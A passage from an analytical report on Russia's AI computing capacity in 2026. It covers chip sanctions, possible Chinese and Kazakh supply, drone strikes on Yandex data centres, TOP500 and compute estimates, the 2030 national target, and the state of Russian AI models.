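China is the obvious alternative supplier. German Gref, Sberbank's chief executive, went there in May 2026 to discuss access to the most advanced Chinese chips, but the talks were inconclusive, a person with knowledge of them told Reuters, according to AsiaOne. It is not public which companies he met or what the obstacle was.

Supply is one likely obstacle. Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI accelerators, lost access to TSMC in 2020 and depends largely on Chinese factories, which cannot buy the most advanced manufacturing equipment. In June 2025 a senior US export-control official estimated that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Output has presumably grown since, but so has demand from Chinese companies that have trouble buying Nvidia chips. No public figure seems to exist for the number of Huawei accelerators in Russia.

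Fear of sanctions also discourages Chinese companies from supplying Russia. Urusov recounts that in March 2022 the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, threatened to essentially shut down SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, if it supplied Russia. The Russia Program reports that Chinese factories were unwilling to make Elbrus and Baikal processors for the same reason. If the unnamed "friendly country" now making Elbrus chips is China, at least one manufacturer there has since agreed to make them. Huawei has less to lose than most companies because it has been under American restrictions since 2019.

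Russian companies clearly want chips, but their interest is not evidence of deliveries. CNews wrote in November 2026 that Russian companies were suffering from a real hunger for chips, and it scheduled a meeting on Chinese alternatives to Nvidia for 3 December.

Even with enough Chinese chips, Sber and Yandex would have to move their software off CUDA. For Huawei's Ascend accelerators, the equivalent platform is called CANN, and an adapter connects it to PyTorch, so ordinary model code may need few changes. The harder work lies below that level:

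- Engineers have to replace any routines that they or others wrote directly for Nvidia hardware, often the ones that matter most for speed.
- They have to switch to Huawei's library for communication between chips and retune how the model is divided among them.
- They have to check that the results still match, usually by training a small model on both systems and comparing the errors step by step.

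Large models can be trained on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei trained one with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 of them in 2025. But Huawei's engineers already knew the hardware well, while Sber has built its training systems around Nvidia since at least 2019 and Yandex since at least 2020. Ascend chips would also have to form a separate cluster instead of extending a machine like Chervonenkis, because they use different links and communication software from Nvidia's. Switching to Ascend would be easier for inference than for training.

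### The drone strikes and the decree

In October 2026 the old Nvidia machines became a target. Two weeks after Russia began striking data centres in Ukraine, Ukrainian drones hit three of Yandex's six data centres within a week, according to *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026). The first, in Sasovo, housed Chervonenkis and Lyapunov. The second was in Kaluga, and the third, in Vladimir, housed Galushkin. Later strikes hit a Sber centre and a server farm of the social network VKontakte, according to *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (Euronews, 2026). It is unclear whether the Sber centre held either Christofari machine.

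Four specialists interviewed by T-invariant were convinced that Yandex's computing capacity had suffered serious damage. The data centres draw in outside air for cooling, so soot from a fire could settle on the circuit boards and short them out. The specialists thought cleaning could take months and replacing damaged Nvidia chips could take years.

Yandex contradicted the specialists on 26 October, announcing that all three supercomputers were undamaged and that it had moved them to new sites. Yandex knows the state of its machines, which the specialists had not inspected, but it also has customers and shareholders to reassure. According to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026), Yandex said that the computers would rejoin its services "once brought back online", so they were still out of use nearly three weeks after the first strike.

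On 2 November Vladimir Putin signed a decree on keeping Russian information systems running. Owners of private data centres must reserve 10% of their space and capacity for the state, and a government commission can authorise the use of data centres abroad if the Federal Security Service (FSB) consents, according to Meduza's *Putin orders private data centers in Russia to reserve 10%* (2026). The Russian publisher Открытые системы explains that the decree permits only temporary use of foreign capacity, to support information resources in Russia. That suits a company restoring a payment service after a strike, but it is unclear whether the commission would also approve a months-long training run abroad.

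### Kazakhstan's Nvidia orders

Kazakhstan is the foreign location mentioned most often. In October 2026 its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, met Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in Astana. During the visit Freedom Holding, a large Kazakh financial group, announced a $2 billion "Sovereign AI Hub". Freedom's head, Timur Turlov, said the company was already placing an order for up to 300 servers with Nvidia's B300, a much newer chip than any in the five Russian supercomputers. If each server holds eight GPUs, the usual number, the order would include up to 2,400 B300s, with a combined peak 16-bit speed roughly ten times that of Chervonenkis.

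On 26 November Tokayev attended Sberbank's AI conference in Moscow and told Putin that Sberbank and Yandex were welcome in Kazakhstan's market. Tokayev called Yandex the biggest employer in Kazakhstan. The newspaper Kommersant, citing unnamed sources, reported that Gref regularly discusses AI development with Tokayev. Sberbank did not comment on the report.

Whether Russian companies will train models on these chips is still speculation. It is technically plausible, since a company can send its data to a distant cluster and download the finished model without the chips entering Russia. Freedom Holding has announced an order but no working cluster, and nobody has published a contract with a Russian customer. AsiaOne reports that Sberbank and Yandex have not said publicly whether they will move any services abroad. Turlov, who was born in Russia, gave up his Russian citizenship in 2022 and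 cut his business links with the country.

The US government could also intervene. In October 2023 it extended its licensing rules for advanced AI chips to several dozen more countries, including Kazakhstan, and a licence can restrict who uses the chips. Sberbank would be a particularly risky customer for a company that depends on Nvidia, because the US Treasury placed full blocking sanctions on the bank in April 2022.

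## How much AI computing power does Russia have, and what does the shortage do to its strategy?

The AI machines that Russian owners have disclosed have a combined peak of about 2 exaflops (2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second) at 16-bit precision, roughly equal to 2,000 Nvidia H100s. Undisclosed chips could make the real total several times larger, but the American company xAI had about 100 times the disclosed total in a single cluster in March 2025. The shortage has led a government working group to propose using foreign GPUs in sensitive state systems, and many Russian businesses now use Chinese models.

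### The TOP500 entries

The TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, is the only source of Russian figures based on a common test. Owners run Linpack, which solves a large system of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic, and submit the result. The November 2026 list has five Russian systems, ranked between 107th and 273rd, according to OpenNET's *Опубликована 68 редакция рейтинга самых высокопроизводительных суперкомпьютеров* (2026). These are the Yandex and Sber machines described in the previous section, and together they reach 69 petaflops (quadrillion operations per second), about 0.35% of the list's total.

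In February 2024, Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko said that Russia was in the world's top ten for supercomputers (www1.ru, *Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko*, 2024). Russia now ranks 20th by number of systems.

The list records past test results, so it still includes Yandex's three machines, which were offline in late October. It omits ordinary servers that run trained models. After the drone strike on Kaluga, Yandex reported that several modules of its data centre there were "completely disabled" (Meduza's *Several modules of Yandex’s data center in Russia completely knocked out* (2026)). No estimate of Russian computing power includes that loss.

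### Machines outside the ranking

Some Russian supercomputer owners publish a speed but no Linpack result. The SecurityLab blog post *Суперкомпьютеры России* (2026) collects these figures and warns against comparing them, because they are for different numerical precisions.

One example is a cluster that an unnamed top-ten Russian bank acquired in 2026. It has 22 servers with H100s and two advertised speeds, over 11 petaflops at 64 bits and over 700 at low precision. If each server holds eight GPUs, both numbers follow from Nvidia's data sheet:

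- 176 × 67 TFLOPS = 11.8 petaflops at 64 bits
- 176 × 3,958 TFLOPS = 697 petaflops at 8 bits, if half the values in one matrix are zeros

The same cluster peaks at 174 petaflops at 16-bit precision with dense matrices, the usual case in training. The cluster is also the clearest sign so far that H100s have reached Russia despite the export controls, though in small numbers.

Moscow State University's MSU-270 has an advertised speed of 400 "AI petaflops" from around 100 accelerators of an undisclosed type, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russian 400 AI PetaFLOPS Supercomputer for AI Comes Online*. That is 4 petaflops per chip, almost exactly the H100's 8-bit speed when it skips zeros in the data. T-invariant's *Sunny Peak of Sparrow Hills* (2024) links the machine's absence from the TOP500 to the secrecy around the university's AI institute, and suggests that it belongs at the top of the list.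 A top ranking is implausible for 100 chips. If they are H100s, they would reach perhaps 4 or 5 petaflops on Linpack, the benchmark used for the TOP500, which is close to the 4.45 petaflops of Uzbekistan's 343rd-ranked cluster.

The table converts the published figures to 16-bit peak speeds, using the GPU counts above and in the previous section.

| System | Published speed, petaflops | Estimated 16-bit peak, petaflops |
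|---|---|---|
| Yandex's three machines | 50.4 (Linpack) | 1,180 |
| Sber's two Christofari machines | 18.6 (Linpack) | 400 |
| Unnamed bank | over 700 (low precision) | 174 |
| MSU-270 | 400 (precision not given) | 100, if H100s |
| cHARISMa, Higher School of Economics | 91 (16-bit) | 91 |
| Govorun, nuclear research institute in Dubna | 58 (low precision) | up to 58 |
| Two clusters of the online retailer Ozon | 20 each (precision not given) | unknown |

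The known values add up to about 2,000 petaflops, or 2 exaflops. Russia owns at least this much computing power, but no one can use all of it to train one model because the chips are split among seven owners at many sites.

Chinese accelerators are also missing from the count. The state bank VTB has tested Chinese GPUs and is deploying them for digital assistants, according to T-invariant's *“Sovereign” AI on Chinese Chips*. The bank was satisfied with them, but an engineer told T-invariant that creating new models on such chips is significantly harder than running existing ones.

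### The 9,000 GPUs at Sber

The largest single estimate is RFE/RL's unconfirmed figure for Sber, about 9,000 GPUs of unknown models acquired since February 2022. The table shows how long a training run of 10²⁵ operations would take if all 9,000 were the same model, ran as one cluster and averaged 40% of their peak speed.

| Type of GPU | Combined 16-bit peak | Time for 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|
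| A4000 | 0.7 exaflops | about 14 months |
| A100 | 2.8 exaflops | about 103 days |
| H100 | 8.9 exaflops | about 33 days |

For the A100, the calculation is 9,000 × 312 × 10¹² × 0.4 = 1.12 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. Dividing 10²⁵ operations by this rate gives 8.9 million seconds. The A4000 row is theoretical because the card has too little memory to get near 40% of its peak speed on a large model.

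Sber may also have spread the GPUs over several sites or bought a mix of types. Many are probably used to run GigaChat for its users rather than to train models. The unnamed bank could be Sber itself, in which case adding the 9,000 GPUs to the table of public machines would count 176 H100s twice.

A training run of 10²⁵ operations is still substantial in 2026. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10²⁶ operations to train. The A100 cluster would need almost three years for 10²⁶. But if some of those models took far less, a company with Sber's supposed hardware could manage a single run of similar size. It would have much more trouble matching the experiments that come before such a run, and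 Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

### Comparison with the United States and China

xAI's Colossus had 200,000 AI chips and drew 300 megawatts in March 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). If they all ran at H100 speed, they would peak at about 200 exaflops and finish the 10²⁵ run in a day and a half. Microsoft bought nearly 500,000 GPUs in 2024 alone, Dobrynin notes, more than 50 times what Sber supposedly collected in three years.

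The next generation of sites is even larger. *Топовые вычислительные системы для суперкомпьютинга и ИИ* (2026), a set of slides on a Moscow State University website, estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre holds about a million accelerators and costs around $50 billion. xAI's second Colossus is meant to reach one gigawatt.

Comparable national totals are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI estimates each cluster's performance by multiplying its number of chips by the speed of one chip, which suits AI better than Linpack does. On this measure, the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025 and China had 15%, according to *AI supercomputers performance share by country*. But the dataset, which Epoch AI no longer updates, covered only 10–20% of world capacity (*GPU Clusters*). It relied on press releases, news articles and other public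 sources, so it would miss undisclosed Russian clusters.

China's LineShine leads the TOP500 with 2.198 exaflops on Linpack (TOP500 (2026)), 32 times the combined total of the five Russian systems. But LineShine runs on CPUs, so its score is a poor measure of China's AI computing power. The cluster of about 6,000 Huawei accelerators that the company used for a training run in 2025 is a better comparison. It had roughly the same 16-bit speed as all the publicly known Russian machines combined.

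### The 2030 target

Russia's first national AI strategy, from October 2019, set only qualitative goals for 2024 and 2030, according to CSET's English translation, *Decree of the President of the Russian Federation* (2019). In February 2024 Vladimir Putin approved a revision with numerical targets, including at least 1 exaflops of supercomputing power for AI by 2030, up from 0.073 exaflops in 2022.

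The target doesn't specify a numerical precision, which greatly affects how much hardware it requires. About 1,000 H100s reach 1 exaflops at 16 bits, but reaching it at 64 bits takes about 15,000. The baseline suggests that the drafters meant 64 bits. In 2022 the TOP500 list included seven Russian systems: the five still on it, Moscow State University's Lomonosov-2 and a small cluster of the mobile operator MTS. Their Linpack results total 0.0737 exaflops. At 16 bits, the five Yandex and Sber machines would already have passed the target in 2021, with about 1.6 exaflops.

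If this reading is right, Russia has made no visible progress. The two smallest machines have dropped out of the ranking, and the listed total has fallen to 0.069 exaflops. Adding the unlisted machines with a published 64-bit speed would raise the total to about 0.09 exaflops.

A 64-bit target is also a strange goal for AI. Nvidia's B300, one of the best training chips on the market, has almost no 64-bit hardware, so Russia would need more than 800,000 of them to reach 1 exaflops at 64-bit precision. A few thousand B300s would transform Russian AI but barely change the official statistics.

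In late 2023 the industry group Digital Economy suggested that Russia could build ten supercomputers with 10,000 to 15,000 H100-class GPUs by 2030, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia sets hopes on supercomputers*. If that is the total for all ten, it is close to what the target requires. Such GPUs cost $30,000–40,000 each before the markup for parallel imports, according to The Bell's *How Russia is losing the AI race*. At that price, 15,000 would cost $450–600 million, plus servers and networks. Sberbank alone earned about $17 billion in 2024, so Russia could afford the chips if it could find a seller.

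At Sberbank's AI conference on 26 November 2026, Putin named electricity, power grids and complex components as "bottlenecks in the technological race" and called for massive new investment, AsiaOne reports. At Colossus's rate of 1.5 kilowatts per chip, 15,000 H100s would need 22 megawatts, which is very little for a country of Russia's size. Electricity would become a real constraint only if Russia could get hundreds of thousands of chips.

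### Foreign GPUs in state systems

For years the government has pushed operators of critical infrastructure towards Russian hardware. On 12 October 2026 a working group under a government subcommission proposed an exception for AI. It would allow foreign GPUs in "trusted" systems, the approved combinations of hardware and software that run state databases and important critical infrastructure. According to CNews, the group proposed this because Russia has no suitable GPUs of its own. The Ministry of Digital Development replied that all the relevant agencies would have to agree and that cybersecurity requirements would still apply.

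The proposal reflects what Russian companies already do, but it weakens the case for the rest of the system. A GPU holds the data it processes in its own memory and needs its maker's driver, which usually has deep access to the operating system. Isolating the machine from the internet reduces the risk of spying, but the machine still depends on a supplier that has left Russia.

The working group also raised the problem that foreign equipment works poorly with Russian software. Elbrus is an extreme case because Nvidia publishes no driver for it. Agencies that want GPUs would therefore probably choose servers with Intel or AMD processors, and MCST would lose some of the state customers it depends on.

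### Sovereignty rules and Chinese models

Russia is tightening its rules for AI models. On 8 July 2026 the State Duma passed the country's first comprehensive AI law, according to *The Kremlin*, an article from the Indian foreign policy institute Gateway House. Models that pass a security check by federal bodies can be classed as "trusted" and get preference in state procurement. AI systems must also conform to "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values", a requirement the Russian IT industry has criticised.

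The state oil company Rosneft has objected to a related requirement that only Russian companies develop and train the models, using Russian data. It called this technically unworkable, according to Charter97's *Санкции оставили Россию без передовых чипов для развития ИИ* (2026). Charter97 is a Belarusian opposition outlet, but Rosneft is close to the Kremlin and has no obvious reason to exaggerate Russia's weakness. The data condition alone would be hard to meet, because large models train on trillions of tokens and Russian makes up only about 6% of Common Crawl, the web archive that most developers start from. Few Russian companies besides Sber and Yandex have the chips to train a large model.

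Businesses meanwhile use what works. The Moscow Times' *Russian Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Demand Surges* (2026) gives figures from Russian cloud companies:

- Customers of MTS's cloud used 400 billion tokens from Chinese models in the first half of 2026, 11 times as many as in all of 2025.
- On Yandex's own platform, the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek accounted for 35% of tokens and OpenAI's open models for another 7.5%.

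The weights of these models are public, so a Russian company can run them on its own servers without sending data abroad. The MTS figure averages about 26,000 tokens per second, which a few dozen modern GPUs could probably handle, so the chip shortage is much less of a problem for using AI than for creating it. But when Russian companies adopt Qwen, fewer customers are left to pay for training a Russian model.

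### How good are Russian models?

Alexander Vedyakhin, Sberbank's first deputy chief executive, has told Reuters that GigaChat rivals leading Western models, but conceded that sanctions limit the company's computing power. In September 2026, Sberbank's chief executive, Gref, and Yandex's director of AI development, Alexander Krainov, acknowledged that Russia lags behind the United States and China, according to BFM.ru's *«Сбер» и «Яндекс» признали отставание российской ИИ-отрасли от Китая и США* (2026). Their admission is more credible than Vedyakhin's claim about GigaChat because both men sell AI and have an interest in saying the opposite.

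In early 2025, the models of Sber and Yandex ranked 12th and 17th out of 44 on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers, according to Dobrynin. That is respectable for companies with so few chips, but Dubow (2025) found that Russian models trailed American ones even in Russian. He also equated GigaChat MAX, with 20 billion parameters, with GPT-3.5, but OpenAI has never published GPT-3.5's size. There seems to be no comparable independent test of the versions released in late 2026.

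Yandex has shown that it can still train a large model. In September 2026 it released the weights of Alice AI Foundation, which it had trained from scratch, according to CNews. The model is a mixture of experts, so each token passes through only part of the network, in this case 80 billion parameters. If Yandex trained it on 15 trillion tokens, a typical amount, the run would take 6 × 80 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 14 months on its Chervonenkis supercomputer at 40% of peak speed. Few companies would wait that long, so Yandex probably used much less data, several of its machines, or chips it has not disclosed.

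### Chips or institutions?

Kiselev (2026), in Carnegie's *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, blames weak property rights, the lack of independent courts and the concentration of political power more than a shortage of chips. He argues that these conditions leave entrepreneurs with little reason to build anything ambitious in Russia. His best example is Nebius, a Dutch company set up by Yandex's founder, Arkady Volozh, which signed a multi-billion-dollar contract with Microsoft for AI computing power. He describes GigaChat, by contrast, as a niche product for the domestic market, especially the state.

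The Nebius example is ambiguous, because leaving Russia also gave the company the right to buy Nvidia chips. China is a bigger problem for the argument, because it too concentrates power in a small circle, yet it has the world's second-largest AI industry.

The loss of talent is easier to document. About 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the sector's workforce, left Russia in 2022, according to the digital minister. According to Dobrynin, a developer of Sber's image generator Kandinsky joked that almost all of Russia's best specialists in the field had ended up in one rented apartment in Yerevan. The Bell lists the lack of top researchers alongside the lack of GPUs.

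DeepSeek's example suggests how much such people matter. The Chinese company trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which calculate about as fast as H100s. Russia's public machines have the same total speed, though they are scattered, and no Russian laboratory has produced a model nearly as influential as V3.

The gap between Russian and American AI hardware has grown quickly, and talent doesn't explain why. In January 2022 Meta announced a cluster with 6,080 A100s, one of the largest AI machines in the world at the time. Yandex's Chervonenkis had about a quarter as many of the same chips. Three years later xAI's Colossus was roughly 400 times as fast as Chervonenkis. Sanctions account for much of that change, though probably not most of it. American technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, while Yandex's annual revenue is at most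 in the low tens of billions, so Russia would have fallen far behind even with free access to Nvidia's chips.
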